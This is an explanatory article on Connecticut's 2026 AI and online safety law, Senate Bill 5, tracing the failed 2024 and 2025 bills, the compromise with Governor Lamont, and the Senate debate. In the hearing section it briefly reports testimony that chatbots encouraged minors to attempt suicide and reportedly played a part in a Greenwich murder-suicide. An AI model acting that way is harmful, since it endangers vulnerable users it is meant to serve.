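# Connecticut's Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (Senate Bill 5 of 2026)

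## What the law is and what a reader needs to know first

Senate Bill 5 is a Connecticut law on artificial intelligence and on the safety of children online. The state Senate passed it 32–4 on April 21, 2026, the House passed it 131–17 on May 1, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27 as Public Act 26-15 ("the Act"). Members of both parties voted for it, after the legislature and the governor had failed for several years to agree on a bill.

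The Act has 39 sections and runs to 74 pages. Companies that sell AI subscriptions must tell customers about limits on the service. Developers of the largest AI models may not punish employees who report grave dangers. Operators of AI companions, which are chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user, must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and they face further limits when the user is a minor. Employers must tell applicants and staff when software strongly influences a decision about them, and must tell the state whether a mass layoff is related to AI. Large providers of image, audio and video generators must mark what their systems produce. Social media companies will need a parent's consent before they show a minor a personalized feed. Other sections cover state agencies' own use of AI, an online "AI Academy", the school curriculum, a plan for a regulatory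 sandbox (where companies test products under relaxed legal requirements) and a trial of private bodies that check AI models for safety.

The law's official title is *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), which does not mention AI. Its better-known name, the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, dates from the day of the House vote, when the bill was "rebranded" (CT Mirror, 2026). Some supporters shorten this to the C.A.R.T. Act. Neither version appears in the text of the law. The legislature's nonpartisan lawyers explain in the Connecticut General Assembly's *About Bills* that the state's statutes rarely use short titles, and that even an official title has no legal effect.

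Governor Lamont approved the Act on May 27, according to its last page. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026) announced that he would sign it on June 2, but that was the date of the ceremony.

### How a Connecticut bill becomes law

Connecticut's legislature, the General Assembly, meets from early January to early June in odd-numbered years and from early February to early May in even-numbered years. A bill fails if it has not passed both chambers by the last day of the session, so its supporters need the leaders of each chamber to give it time on the floor as well as a majority in its favor. The 2026 session ended on May 6, five days after the House vote on SB 5.

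Committees do the early work on bills. According to a State of Connecticut guide, senators and representatives sit on the same committees, unlike in Congress and most other states. One public hearing and one committee vote therefore serve both chambers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026) shows that SB 5 went to the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection, on February 4. The committee held a hearing on March 4 and endorsed a rewritten text on March 16. Bills that touch on other committees' subjects go to those committees too, such as Appropriations for bills that spend money. SB 5 went to two more. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), a plain-language account by nonpartisan staff, gives the votes as 21–0 in General Law, 33–7 in Judiciary and 41–12 in Appropriations.

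Legislators can offer amendments on the floor, including a strike-all amendment, which replaces the whole bill. SB 5 became law through one. The text that the Senate adopted on April 21 begins with the instruction to "strike everything after the enacting clause", which is the formal sentence that opens every Connecticut act. The bill kept its number and title, but much of its content changed. According to the Office of Legislative Research, the amendment removed a planned Technology Advisory Board and an AI workforce research hub, among other things. It added the social media rules for minors, the trial of independent safety checks and a new section on marking AI-generated media.

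A summary of SB 5 written in March describes a different version of the bill. The legislature's history page still has a statement of purpose that lists the advisory board and the research hub. The legislature's lawyers warn against relying on such statements, since only the language of the bill controls its meaning.

The House adopted the Senate's text unchanged on May 1. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate with less than a week left in the session.

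A bill that has passed both chambers becomes a "public act" and receives a number, but it is not yet law. According to a flowchart from the Connecticut General Assembly, the governor can sign it, veto it or do nothing. If the governor does nothing, it becomes law after five days if the legislature is in session, or 15 days if it has adjourned. SB 5 received its public act number on May 11 and reached Lamont on May 14. He signed it on May 27.

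Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the elected members of each chamber, or 24 of 36 senators and 101 of 151 representatives, to pass the bill again. SB 5 had more votes than that in both chambers, but the governor has more power than these counts suggest. Connecticut Public (2024) reported in May 2024 that Lamont had vetoed a handful of bills every year since taking office in 2019, and that the General Assembly had let those vetoes stand. A veto threat can also stop a bill before both chambers vote on it. The 2025 AI bill passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House, which CT Mirror attributes to such a threat.

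### The main actors

Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, was SB 5's lead author and co-chairs the General Law Committee for the Senate. Representative Roland Lemar, a Democrat from New Haven, is the committee's House co-chair and opened the House debate. Governor Lamont, also a Democrat, had long worried that too much regulation would hurt business and innovation in the state. *Connecticut remains blue amid national blue wave in midterm elections* (Larkin, 2026) reports that he won a third consecutive term in November 2026, so he can still shape what follows the Act. Attorney General William Tong, the state's chief civil lawyer, backed many of the bill's ideas in the first days of the session and is now responsible for enforcing most of its rules for business.

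The press release from the Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), credits Lamont, Tong and Maroney with writing the law together. CT Mirror's account partly supports this, since Maroney's bill took in provisions from two bills the governor had requested.

### Unfair trade practices and the right to sue

Connecticut enforces most of the Act's rules for business through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, which dates from 1973. A company that breaks one of those rules violates CUTPA, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade. CUTPA is modeled on the federal statute that the Federal Trade Commission enforces, and Connecticut's courts look to federal decisions when they interpret CUTPA.

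*Statutory CUTPA Violations* (Chen, 2023) describes two ways in which conduct can violate the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA). A court may decide from the facts that a business acted unfairly or deceptively, or a statute may declare in advance that certain conduct is a violation, which lawyers call a *per se* violation. Chen lists odometer tampering as a *per se* violation, so a buyer who proves that a dealer wound back a car's odometer does not also have to persuade a judge that it was unfair.

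The Act adds its own rules to that list. If an AI company leaves out a notice that the Act requires, the state has to show only that the notice was missing, not that the omission misled anyone.

The AI company is, however, much better off than the car dealer when it comes to private lawsuits. A cheated car buyer doesn't have to wait for the state to act, because CUTPA contains a private right of action, which lets anyone who loses money or property through an unfair practice sue to recover the loss. The court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, and buyers in the same position can sue together as a class. According to the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)*, private suits are the most common use of CUTPA.

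For most of its rules, the Act removes this right to sue and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General alone. The law firm Wiggin and Dana traces the practice to the state's 2022 data privacy law. The firm's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) counts four CUTPA provisions of this kind before the 2026 session and twelve after it, almost all of them about technology. Several of these provisions reserve enforcement to the Attorney General, exclude the section of CUTPA that allows private suits, and also state that nothing in them creates a right to sue. The firm reads this repetition as a sign that legislators knew how much they were taking away and wanted to prevent any dispute about it.

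A customer who never received a required notice can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue under the Act, either alone or in a class action. How often the rules are enforced will depend on the staff and priorities of the Attorney General's office. People can still sue on other legal grounds, and the Act's section on independent safety checks sets a rule of evidence for private lawsuits over injuries that AI models cause.

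### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A state cannot enforce a rule that conflicts with a valid federal statute or that covers a subject Congress has barred the states from regulating. The Act's social media section avoids one such conflict by imposing no liability that would be inconsistent with the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

The larger dispute is over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. The Trump administration argues for one national standard instead of differing state rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) grouped Connecticut with California, Colorado and other states that have enacted AI laws despite an executive order from President Trump meant to preempt or penalize burdensome state regulation. An executive order is not a statute and does not by itself cancel a state law, but action by Congress,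 the courts or federal agencies could threaten the Act.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

The Act's general definition of artificial intelligence covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The outputs may be content, decisions, predictions or recommendations, and the system's objective may be explicit or implicit.

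Whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on whether it "infers". A cash register that adds sales tax at a fixed rate applies a rule that somebody wrote, so it probably falls outside the definition. The definition does cover a program that estimates from past purchases what a customer will buy next, a chatbot that composes an answer to a question, an email filter that has learned from millions of messages which ones are junk, and a thermostat that predicts when a family will be home and turns up the heat. It sets no minimum for size, novelty or danger, so the thermostat is in the same category as the most powerful chatbot on the market. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) notes that the law matters to employers and ordinary businesses that use AI-enabled tools as well as to technology companies.

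This wording appears in three places in the Act, and several other sections rely on it. However, the yearly inventory of AI systems in state agencies still uses an older, longer definition that includes systems designed to "think or act like a human".

Each of the main parts sets its own scope, which is narrower than the general definition. If one set of duties applied to everything under that definition, a shop owner with a smart thermostat would have to comply with rules written for chatbots.

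| Part of the Act | What brings a product or company within it |
|---|---|
| AI subscriptions | A consumer in Connecticut pays for a product that uses AI |
| Frontier developers | The developer trains, or intends to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| AI companions | The system gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many interactions; seven exclusions apply |
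| Employment decision tools | The tool's output is a substantial factor in a decision such as hiring or firing |
| Marking of AI-generated media | The system makes images, audio or video, is open to the public and has more than one million users a month |
| Social media and minors | Recommending users' posts is a significant part of the service; platforms that mainly sell goods are exempt |

The subscription rule uses the general definition and adds little beyond a payment condition, so it remains broad. The rule on employment tools instead uses its own definition, which covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, whether or not the technology infers anything. Spreadsheets and calculators are exempt only to the extent that they do not materially influence the decision. A spreadsheet that scores job applicants by a fixed formula could therefore count as an employment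 decision tool if the employer relied on the scores.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the Act a targeted approach, with separate rules for particular uses of AI instead of one comprehensive set. A company has to check whether each part applies to it. For example, a company that sells a picture generator by monthly subscription to 50,000 people must give its Connecticut customers the subscription notice, but it is far too small for the rule on marking images to apply.

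## The earlier bills and why they failed, 2023 to 2025

Before Connecticut settled on separate rules for particular uses of AI, Senator Maroney tried twice to pass a broader law. His bills of 2024 and 2025 would have applied the same requirements to any AI system that helped decide who got a job, a loan or an apartment. The Senate passed both bills, but the House never voted on them because Governor Lamont threatened a veto each time.

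### The 2023 law on the state's own systems

The state's first AI law passed more easily, since it applied mainly to the government. The House gave it final approval unanimously on May 30, 2023, and Lamont signed it on June 7 as Public Act 23-16. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), which began as SB 1103, required the Department of Administrative Services to list every AI system in use at a state agency by the end of 2023, repeat the inventory each year and publish the results. Each entry names the system and its vendor, and describes its uses. It also records whether the system makes or supports decisions, and whether it had an impact assessment (a study of the harm it might do) before the agency adopted it.

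Since February 1, 2024, agencies have had to complete such an assessment before using an AI system. The aim is to prevent unlawful discrimination and unlawful "disparate impact", meaning a worse effect on a protected group, even if unintended. An agency may not adopt a system that the agency's head believes would have either effect. The agency that wants the system therefore largely decides whether it passes, although the Department of Administrative Services must keep checking systems already in use. The courts have similar duties over their own AI.

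The 2023 law also set up a working group to recommend rules for private companies, with the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" as a starting point. *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI* (2023), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the law as less ambitious than the original proposal but as groundwork for a private-sector bill the following year. That bill, SB 2 of 2024, included many of the working group's consensus recommendations, according to *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024), published by the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), a business lobby.

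### High-risk systems and consequential decisions

SB 2 of 2024 and SB 2 of 2025 classified software by the decisions it influenced. A system was "high-risk" if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person. In the 2025 bill, these decisions concerned jobs, education, credit, housing, insurance, legal services, essential government services and health care. A spreadsheet normally fell outside the category unless it was a substantial factor in such a decision.

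SB 2 would have required companies that made or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Under that standard, which comes from accident law, a shopkeeper who mops up spills and puts out a warning sign is not liable for every fall. Similarly, a company whose system treated women worse than men would not have breached its duty if it had taken sensible precautions against risks that it knew of or could have foreseen.

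The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), dated April 9, describes the fullest version of the 2025 bill. If, for example, a landlord used a scoring program to screen tenants, the program's "developer" would have had to tell the landlord what kinds of data it had trained the program on, how it had tested for discrimination and the program's known limits. Another company that built the program into its own property management software would have been an "integrator" and would have needed a contract settling which of the two would supply this information.

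The landlord, as the "deployer", had the most duties. Before using the program, the landlord needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment, which had to be renewed every year and after any major change to the system. The landlord also had to notify applicants before the program played a part in a decision about them. A rejected applicant could learn the main reasons, how far the program had contributed, what data it had used, and where that data came from. The applicant could correct mistakes in the data and appeal a decision based on them, with a human review where technically feasible.

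An applicant could appeal only if the data were wrong. Someone whom the program scored unfairly on accurate data had to rely on the duty of reasonable care, which only the Attorney General could enforce. Companies had a one-year grace period to correct violations, and private parties could not sue under the bill. A company that met the bill's detailed requirements also had a presumption in its favor, which the state could try to rebut.

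The 2024 bill had the same core as the 2025 bill, but it set an earlier deadline for developers (July 1, 2025, rather than October 1, 2026) and defined discrimination more broadly. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) referred to "unjustified" differences in treatment, while the 2025 bill covered only "unlawful" ones. The 2025 bill would therefore have required companies to look for discrimination that was already illegal, without prohibiting any new kind.

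The definition of a high-risk system mattered just as much. In April 2024, CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) described an amended text that covered only systems that made a decision or were a "controlling factor" in it. Scherer (2024), a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected in written testimony that an employer could decide that its own software was not controlling, and that applicants would then not be told about the software and could not challenge the employer's decision. Scherer pointed to New York City's hiring law, which has a similar limit. Researchers had found that few companies there were carrying out the required audits or making the required disclosures. The 2025 bill used "substantial factor" instead, but it excluded cases in which a person with authority to change the system's output had meaningfully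 considered the data.

### The 2024 vote

The Senate passed the first SB 2 on April 24, 2024, by 24 votes to 12, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against. A compromise offered two days earlier had not won over Lamont. The governor thought the bill premature and preferred action by Congress or by several states together, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024).

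That put House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat, between the governor and the bill's author. By not calling a vote, Ritter could spare Lamont from having to threaten a veto openly. But after the Senate vote, Ritter indicated that he might call the bill unless the administration said outright that Lamont would veto it. Lamont then told reporters that he would. CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) records that the decision not to hold a vote came shortly afterward, and the bill died when the session ended on May 8. Colorado enacted a similar law the same month. Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported that Maroney promised to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition".

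### Judged by systems they could not see

Maroney's case for the bills began with how common these tools had become. In Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*, the senator said that eight in ten companies used AI to help make employment decisions and that more than half of large landlords used it to screen tenants. Maroney also cited University of Washington research finding that AI résumé-screening tools strongly favored white-sounding and male names. This is good evidence that such tools can discriminate, though it does not show how many people in Connecticut had lost a job or an apartment because of one. Supporters could answer that nobody could count those people, since applicants often did not know that software had played a part.

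This was also the best reply to the governor's argument that existing discrimination law covered AI. The law did cover it, but an applicant who receives a form rejection has little reason to suspect that a program scored the application and no easy way to find out.

The General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes the testimony from the public hearing on February 26, 2025. The state's civil rights agency, the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, strongly supported the bill, as did the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Many other likely allies thought it was too weak. The Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, wanted public employees' unions to have the right to bargain over AI at work. Consumer Reports and the teachers' union AFT wanted people to be able to sue. The NAACP's state conference opposed the bill unless legislators closed its loopholes.

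The ACLU of Connecticut objected that a company had to complete an impact assessment but did not have to fix any discrimination it found. The duty of reasonable care partly answers this objection, because ignoring a known problem is hard to defend as reasonable care. But the company would still have had the benefit of a presumption that it had used such care.

### The patchwork and competitiveness

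Lamont worried mainly about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut's would probably be stricter and broader than most. Dan O'Keefe, the governor's chief innovation officer and economic development commissioner, argued the governor's case at the February hearing. CT Mirror reported that he warned of a "chilling effect" on the economy and said that a state with 1% of the country's population had no reason to be second only to Colorado in regulating AI. According to the committee's report, he also feared that companies would leave rather than comply, and wanted Connecticut to strengthen existing laws and work with neighboring states.

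Business groups had more practical complaints. CBIA's Chris Davis said that many small firms lacked the time and money for yearly assessments and might give up useful AI tools instead, according to the Hartford Business Journal. Hospitals asked for an exemption because they thought the definitions covered almost every use of AI in medicine. Thierer (2025) testified for a free-market think tank in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*. According to the committee's summary, Thierer compared the bill to the European Union's rules and blamed those rules for Europe's weakness in technology.

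The evidence for these fears was thin. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, estimated that compliance would cost about $224 million in Connecticut, but that figure did not measure how many companies would leave or how much investment the state would lose. A letter to Ritter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Even if the forecast is right, it does not show how a Connecticut law would affect the state's share. O'Keefe gave historical examples of economies that had suffered after trying to ban a technology, but SB 2 did not ban anything.

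Companies disagreed about the bills. Microsoft and IBM supported the 2024 bill, and Maroney said that Google had moved from opposition to neutrality. The Consumer Technology Association, most of whose members are small or mid-sized, opposed it. This fits the argument that the burden would fall hardest on smaller firms, since a company like Microsoft already has staff to handle compliance. Yet two managers from VRSim, a small Connecticut software company, testified in favor in 2025. One said that the bill kept extra costs low by limiting testing to bias, and the other said that without clear rules a few very large companies would take over the field. VRSim is only one company, and it also liked the bill's state support for AI businesses.

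No state had yet put a law like SB 2 into effect, so neither side could point to results. Opponents reasonably argued that compliance would cost money and burden small firms most, but they did not show that businesses would leave.

The patchwork argument applied even if no company left, because a company that operates nationally faces higher costs if each state writes its own definitions. CT Mirror (2025) counted Connecticut among eight states attempting comprehensive AI rules that year. Ritter said that Colorado alone was "not enough", but if every legislature applied the same test, the number of states with a law would never grow. Lamont had preferred to leave the matter to Congress, but after the 2024 election Senate President Martin Looney saw no chance of federal action for four years.

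### What the 2025 amendment removed

By the spring of 2025 Maroney was looking for Republican votes. On the morning of May 14, the day of the Senate vote, he announced a version that would encourage companies to prevent discrimination rather than require them to. It would also have protected companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks. This version was still too contentious, and by the evening he had removed the discrimination sections.

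The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) of May 15 shows how little of the original regulation remained.

| Subject | Committee's bill, April 2025 | Bill the Senate passed, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers, integrators and deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessments and risk management | Deployers | Removed |
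| Information about high-risk systems | Developers must supply it to deployers | Removed |
| Information about general-purpose AI models | Developers must supply it | Removed |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Required, with exceptions | Removed |
| Notice that a consumer is dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | Kept |
| Notice, reasons, correction and appeal for consequential decisions | Required | Kept, but no longer for insurance or health care |
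| Regulatory sandbox | A working program | A plan for a program |
| Mass layoffs | Nothing | Employers must disclose any link to AI or other technological change |

A rejected tenant could still learn that a program had played a part in the decision and correct bad data. But nobody had to check whether the program discriminated. If the data were accurate but the scoring was unfair, the tenant would get an explanation but have no further remedy under the bill.

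The Senate approved the amended bill 32 to 4 shortly before midnight, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor. Senator Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican senator, said the bill kept significant consumer protections while reducing the risk of lawsuits. Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat and member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for it but told colleagues that it had "a glaring hole in it". Maroney said he was disappointed that he had not built a coalition large enough to pass the important parts.

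### Why the weaker bill also died

The day after the vote, Governor Lamont called the concessions constructive and agreed to look at them. But he later threatened a veto, Ritter again declined to call the bill for a vote, and it died when the session ended on June 4.

CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) helps explain why the amendment was not enough for business. The group complained that human reviews of adverse decisions would be costly, an objection Maroney could have addressed in another draft. It also worried about how "any substantive regulation of AI use" might affect investment in Connecticut, a concern he could have satisfied only by removing the regulation entirely.

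In May the U.S. House of Representatives gave opponents another reason to wait by passing a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, judged in *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) that the ban would probably block even the disclosure rules left in SB 2. The U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but only at the start of July, four weeks after Connecticut's legislative session had ended.

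### What became law in 2025

Some of Maroney's ideas became law through other bills. The most important for AI was SB 1295, which both chambers passed on June 3, the day before the session ended. Lamont signed it on June 24 as Public Act 25-113. The statement of purpose in the official history of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025) covers social media and the safety of minors but does not mention AI.

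The AI protections came in amendments to the state's data privacy law. CT Mirror (2025) describes three protections. Companies that collect sensitive data must tell consumers if they use personal data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Consumers can refuse to let automated systems use their personal data for significant decisions about housing, insurance, health care, education, criminal justice or employment. They can also question a decision that such a system helped make.

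For housing decisions, SB 1295 also let people correct inaccurate information and have the decision reconsidered. SB 2 would have offered correction and appeal for jobs and loans as well. Consumers also have to invoke the new rights themselves, so the rights are most useful to people who already know or suspect that software is being used to judge them. SB 1295 did not restore the duty of reasonable care that Maroney had dropped from SB 2.

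The state budget included two more parts of the Senate's plan. It made sharing synthetic intimate images of a person without their consent a crime from October 2025, and it provided $500,000 for an online AI academy.

### From high-risk systems to named uses

In 2026 Maroney stopped trying to cover every consequential decision with one set of rules. According to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*, the new bill dealt with specific uses instead. CT Mirror called this "a different approach" and said it mostly avoided the broad new duties for businesses that had stopped the earlier bills.

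Part of SB 5 had been proposed before. In 2025, SB 1484 would have required employers to disclose the role of AI systems in assessing employees and sought to prevent discrimination by those systems, but it got no further than the Judiciary Committee. The amended SB 2 had included the disclosure of AI-related layoffs and the plan for a sandbox, which Lamont also proposed.

Naming particular uses made the bill easier to negotiate, because legislators could change or drop one part without undoing the rest. It also left decisions without their own section outside the new rules. The Act has a section on employment, but none on bank lending, college admissions or rental housing. SB 2 would have regulated the New Haven landlord's scoring program from its design to the tenant's appeal. The program now falls mainly under the 2025 privacy amendments and older discrimination law.

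## The 2026 session: the deal, the debate and the votes

Maroney wrote both SB 5 and the failed bill of 2025, and the Senate passed each by a vote of 32–4. Lamont had threatened to veto the 2025 bill, but he made no such threat against SB 5. Maroney won the governor's agreement by dropping some of his own proposals and adding some of Lamont's.

### The first draft

The General Law Committee received SB 5 on February 4, 2026. The next day Maroney and Tong announced it at a press conference, along with SB 4, a companion bill on data privacy. CT Mirror reports that they emphasized protecting children and teenagers. Lamont already sympathized with that part, and said in February that he agreed with "all the restrictions we're putting on the social bots".

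At that point SB 5 had no full text. The committee voted on February 11 to have one drafted and received it two weeks later, a week before the public hearing. The 97-page draft proposed several new state bodies, including an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office in the Department of Economic and Community Development. The office would have run a "Learning Laboratory" for companies with new AI products. Companies would have paid $5,000 to apply and received an answer within 30 days. Those accepted would have worked with state agencies under a formal agreement, and could have sought a second agreement easing some of the rules they had to follow.

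The draft also gave the public more power to sue than later versions did. According to testimony from NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, a company that broke the draft's rules on AI companions would have faced penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and private lawsuits for actual and punitive damages.

### The hearing on March 4

The General Law Committee's report on SB 5 sorts the witnesses into supporters, opponents and a large group who liked some parts of the bill and wanted changes to others.

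Senate President Looney and the Senate Democrats argued mainly from harm that had already happened, citing minors whom chatbots had encouraged to attempt suicide and a murder-suicide in Greenwich in which a chatbot had reportedly played a part. Teachers and colleges supported the training programs, and the committee heard little disagreement about them. Charter Oak State College, which hoped to expand its own online AI courses under the bill, cited an estimate that AI would affect 145,000 "cognitive-heavy" jobs in the state within one to three years. "Affect" can mean anything from giving workers a new tool to dismissing them.

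Some businesses also favored the bill. Rock Vitale, whose company Easie helps firms adopt AI, praised the choice to focus on employment instead of regulating every important decision. VRSim, the small software company that had backed the 2025 bill, supported this one too.

Unions approved of the bill's direction but thought it too weak. The Connecticut AFL-CIO wanted employers to assess a tool's impact before using it. The AFL-CIO, the teachers' union AFT, the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU and Connecticut Voices for Children, a research and advocacy group, all wanted workers to be able to sue. Connecticut Voices for Children warned that violations would otherwise often go uncorrected. Several of these groups objected to the exception for when a "reasonable person" would realize that a machine was involved, because they thought an employer could too easily decide that its own software was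 obvious.

The most notable change was in the governor's administration. Dan O'Keefe, the economic development commissioner, had argued against the 2025 bill but now supported the AI Academy and the proposed AI Policy Office, which would have been part of his department. He also said, however, that several of the programs needed money that the governor's budget did not include. The heads of the Department of Labor, the Department of Consumer Protection and the Office of Workforce Strategy said the same of their own new duties. The Department of Labor said it lacked the resources for a planned AI Workforce Research Hub.

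Most of the local employers who testified were mainly worried about the rules on hiring tools. The state's restaurant association, its private colleges and its hospitals all asked for changes to them. NECTA, which represents cable and telecommunications companies, wanted the rules to cover only decisions made without human oversight. The hospitals called the hiring rules unworkable but supported the chatbot safeguards for minors. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, saw "no evident reason" for regulation and said that many of its members already used automated tools to screen applicants and schedule shifts. That remark also supports the case for regulation, because it confirms that such tools were in ordinary use in Connecticut.

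The national technology associations opposed the bill more broadly. NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all objected to its definitions, its rules on AI companions and the cost of compliance.

### The committee's text and three rival bills

The General Law Committee endorsed a rewritten bill on March 16 with no votes against. Senator Maroney cited federal inaction in arguing for it that day, saying, "If Washington won't protect us, we will protect ourselves," according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *General Law Committee Advances Bills to Strengthen Consumer Privacy and Online Safety* (2026). The Judiciary Committee endorsed it on April 10 and the Appropriations Committee on April 17, each with some members opposed.

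The rewritten text, which the Connecticut General Assembly published on April 2, replaced the AI Policy Office and the Learning Laboratory with a single section requiring the economic development commissioner to plan a regulatory sandbox. It also made the Attorney General responsible for enforcing two of the main rules for AI companions, on detecting users at risk of suicide and on telling users that they are talking to an AI.

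Meanwhile, three other bills on the same subjects were moving through committees. Lamont had requested two of them, SB 86, on the sandbox and worker training, and HB 5037, on minors' use of social media. The General Law Committee lists Lamont as the sponsor of HB 5037 in partnership with the committee and Tong. The bill had a hearing on February 18 and won committee approval on March 11, five days before SB 5 did (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). It would have limited the hours when apps could send notifications to minors, required companies to count their young users and made platforms show mental health warnings.

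The third bill, SB 435, came from the Labor and Public Employees Committee, which approved it 9–4 on March 19. It was much stricter about hiring tools than SB 5. Under the version described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), an employer that used software to rank job applicants would have had to hire an independent auditor to check the software for bias before using it, and again every year. If the audit found that the software disadvantaged a protected group, the employer could not have used it until it had made corrections that the labor commissioner approved. A trained person would have had to review every decision. Rejected applicants would have received the main reasons and could have examined the data, corrected errors and appealed to a human reviewer. Applicants or a union could also have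 sued.

### What each side gave up

On April 21 Maroney combined these proposals in a 71-page strike-all amendment, known as Senate Amendment "A" or LCO 4418.

| Proposal | Where it came from | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Office and Learning Laboratory | First draft of SB 5 | Dropped in March |
| Plan for a regulatory sandbox | Lamont's SB 86; also in the 2025 bill | In SB 5 from March |
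| Social media rules for minors | Lamont's HB 5037 | Added on April 21 |
| Notice that a tool influences an employment decision | SB 5 and SB 435 | Kept |
| Explanation of an adverse employment decision | SB 5 and SB 435 | Dropped at the request of the governor's office |
| Independent bias audits, and lawsuits by workers over hiring tools | SB 435 | Left out |
| Technology Advisory Board and AI Workforce Research Hub | First draft of SB 5 | Dropped on April 21 |
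| Trial of independent safety checks | Resembles a proposal made at the hearing | Added on April 21 |

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, had asked the committee at the March hearing to write the last of these ideas into the bill.

CT Mirror read the amendment as a sign that Lamont would now let his own proposals pass or fail with Maroney's. If the House again refused to vote on the bill, or if Lamont vetoed it, he would lose the social media rules as well. He could still have pursued HB 5037 separately, since it was waiting for a House vote, but the session had only two weeks left.

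The sandbox was probably a smaller part of the deal than it looks. The committee's text already contained the plan in almost the same words, although CT Mirror describes it as one of the provisions added by the amendment. The amendment mainly added an instruction to explore a shared program with other states. The social media rules were the larger concession to Lamont, and they made the bill longer and more open to legal challenge.

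Maroney's largest known concession was dropping a section that would have required employers to give a "high-level statement" of the reasons for an adverse decision, such as turning someone down for a job. He told Pluribus News that the governor's office had asked for the change. Employers had complained about this kind of requirement, and the American Staffing Association had testified that sending notices after a decision was not feasible.

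With that section gone, the insurer in Hartford must tell an applicant that software will influence the decision, but the Act does not require it to explain to a rejected applicant why the software gave a low score. Even the amended SB 2 of 2025 would have required reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal. To get a bill that the governor would sign, Maroney accepted weaker protections on this point than the Senate had passed the year before.

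The unions also got less than they sought. According to CT Mirror, SB 5 included a Labor Committee provision on automated employment decisions. But the requirements that would have cost employers the most remained in SB 435. That bill was still on the Senate calendar on May 4, two days before the session ended, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026).

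### The Senate debate

Maroney introduced the strike-all amendment on the afternoon of April 21, and the Senate voted on it that day after several hours of debate. For most of the first hour, Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican on the General Law Committee, asked Maroney to explain the bill to their colleagues.

Senator Rob Sampson, a Republican from Wolcott, protested that he had only just received the text, which he called perhaps the third or fourth strike-all amendment in about 24 hours. The General Assembly's history of the bill lists three amendments, including the one that passed. Maroney had told CT Mirror that morning that time was running out and that "we're trying to combine where we can".

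Sampson had a fair point about procedure. Senators had only hours to check how the pieces fitted together, and the trial of independent safety checks had not been in the committee's text, although much of the content had been public for weeks in the committee's version of SB 5 and in HB 5037. Combining the bills also undercut Maroney's promise of a narrower approach than in earlier years. CT Mirror judged that the additions brought SB 5 closer to the size and breadth of the original SB 2. Senator Henri Martin, a Republican from Bristol, had suggested shortly before the debate that the Senate should "really keep it simple".

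Senator Stephen Harding, the Republican leader, objected to the state acting at all. He thought Congress should write the rules, and feared having one small state regulate a technology that was still largely unknown and changed by the second. Looney replied that history would "not look with favor on those who say that we should wait". He had argued at a CBIA event in March that the absence of federal action left a gap for the states to fill.

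Harding and Looney disagreed more about what to do until Congress acted than about who should ideally regulate AI. Harding also argued that rules for a fast-changing technology may soon be out of date, but this applies to federal rules too. Legislators can amend a state law, and a one-year delay would not have made the technology more settled, though companies have to pay to comply each time the rules change.

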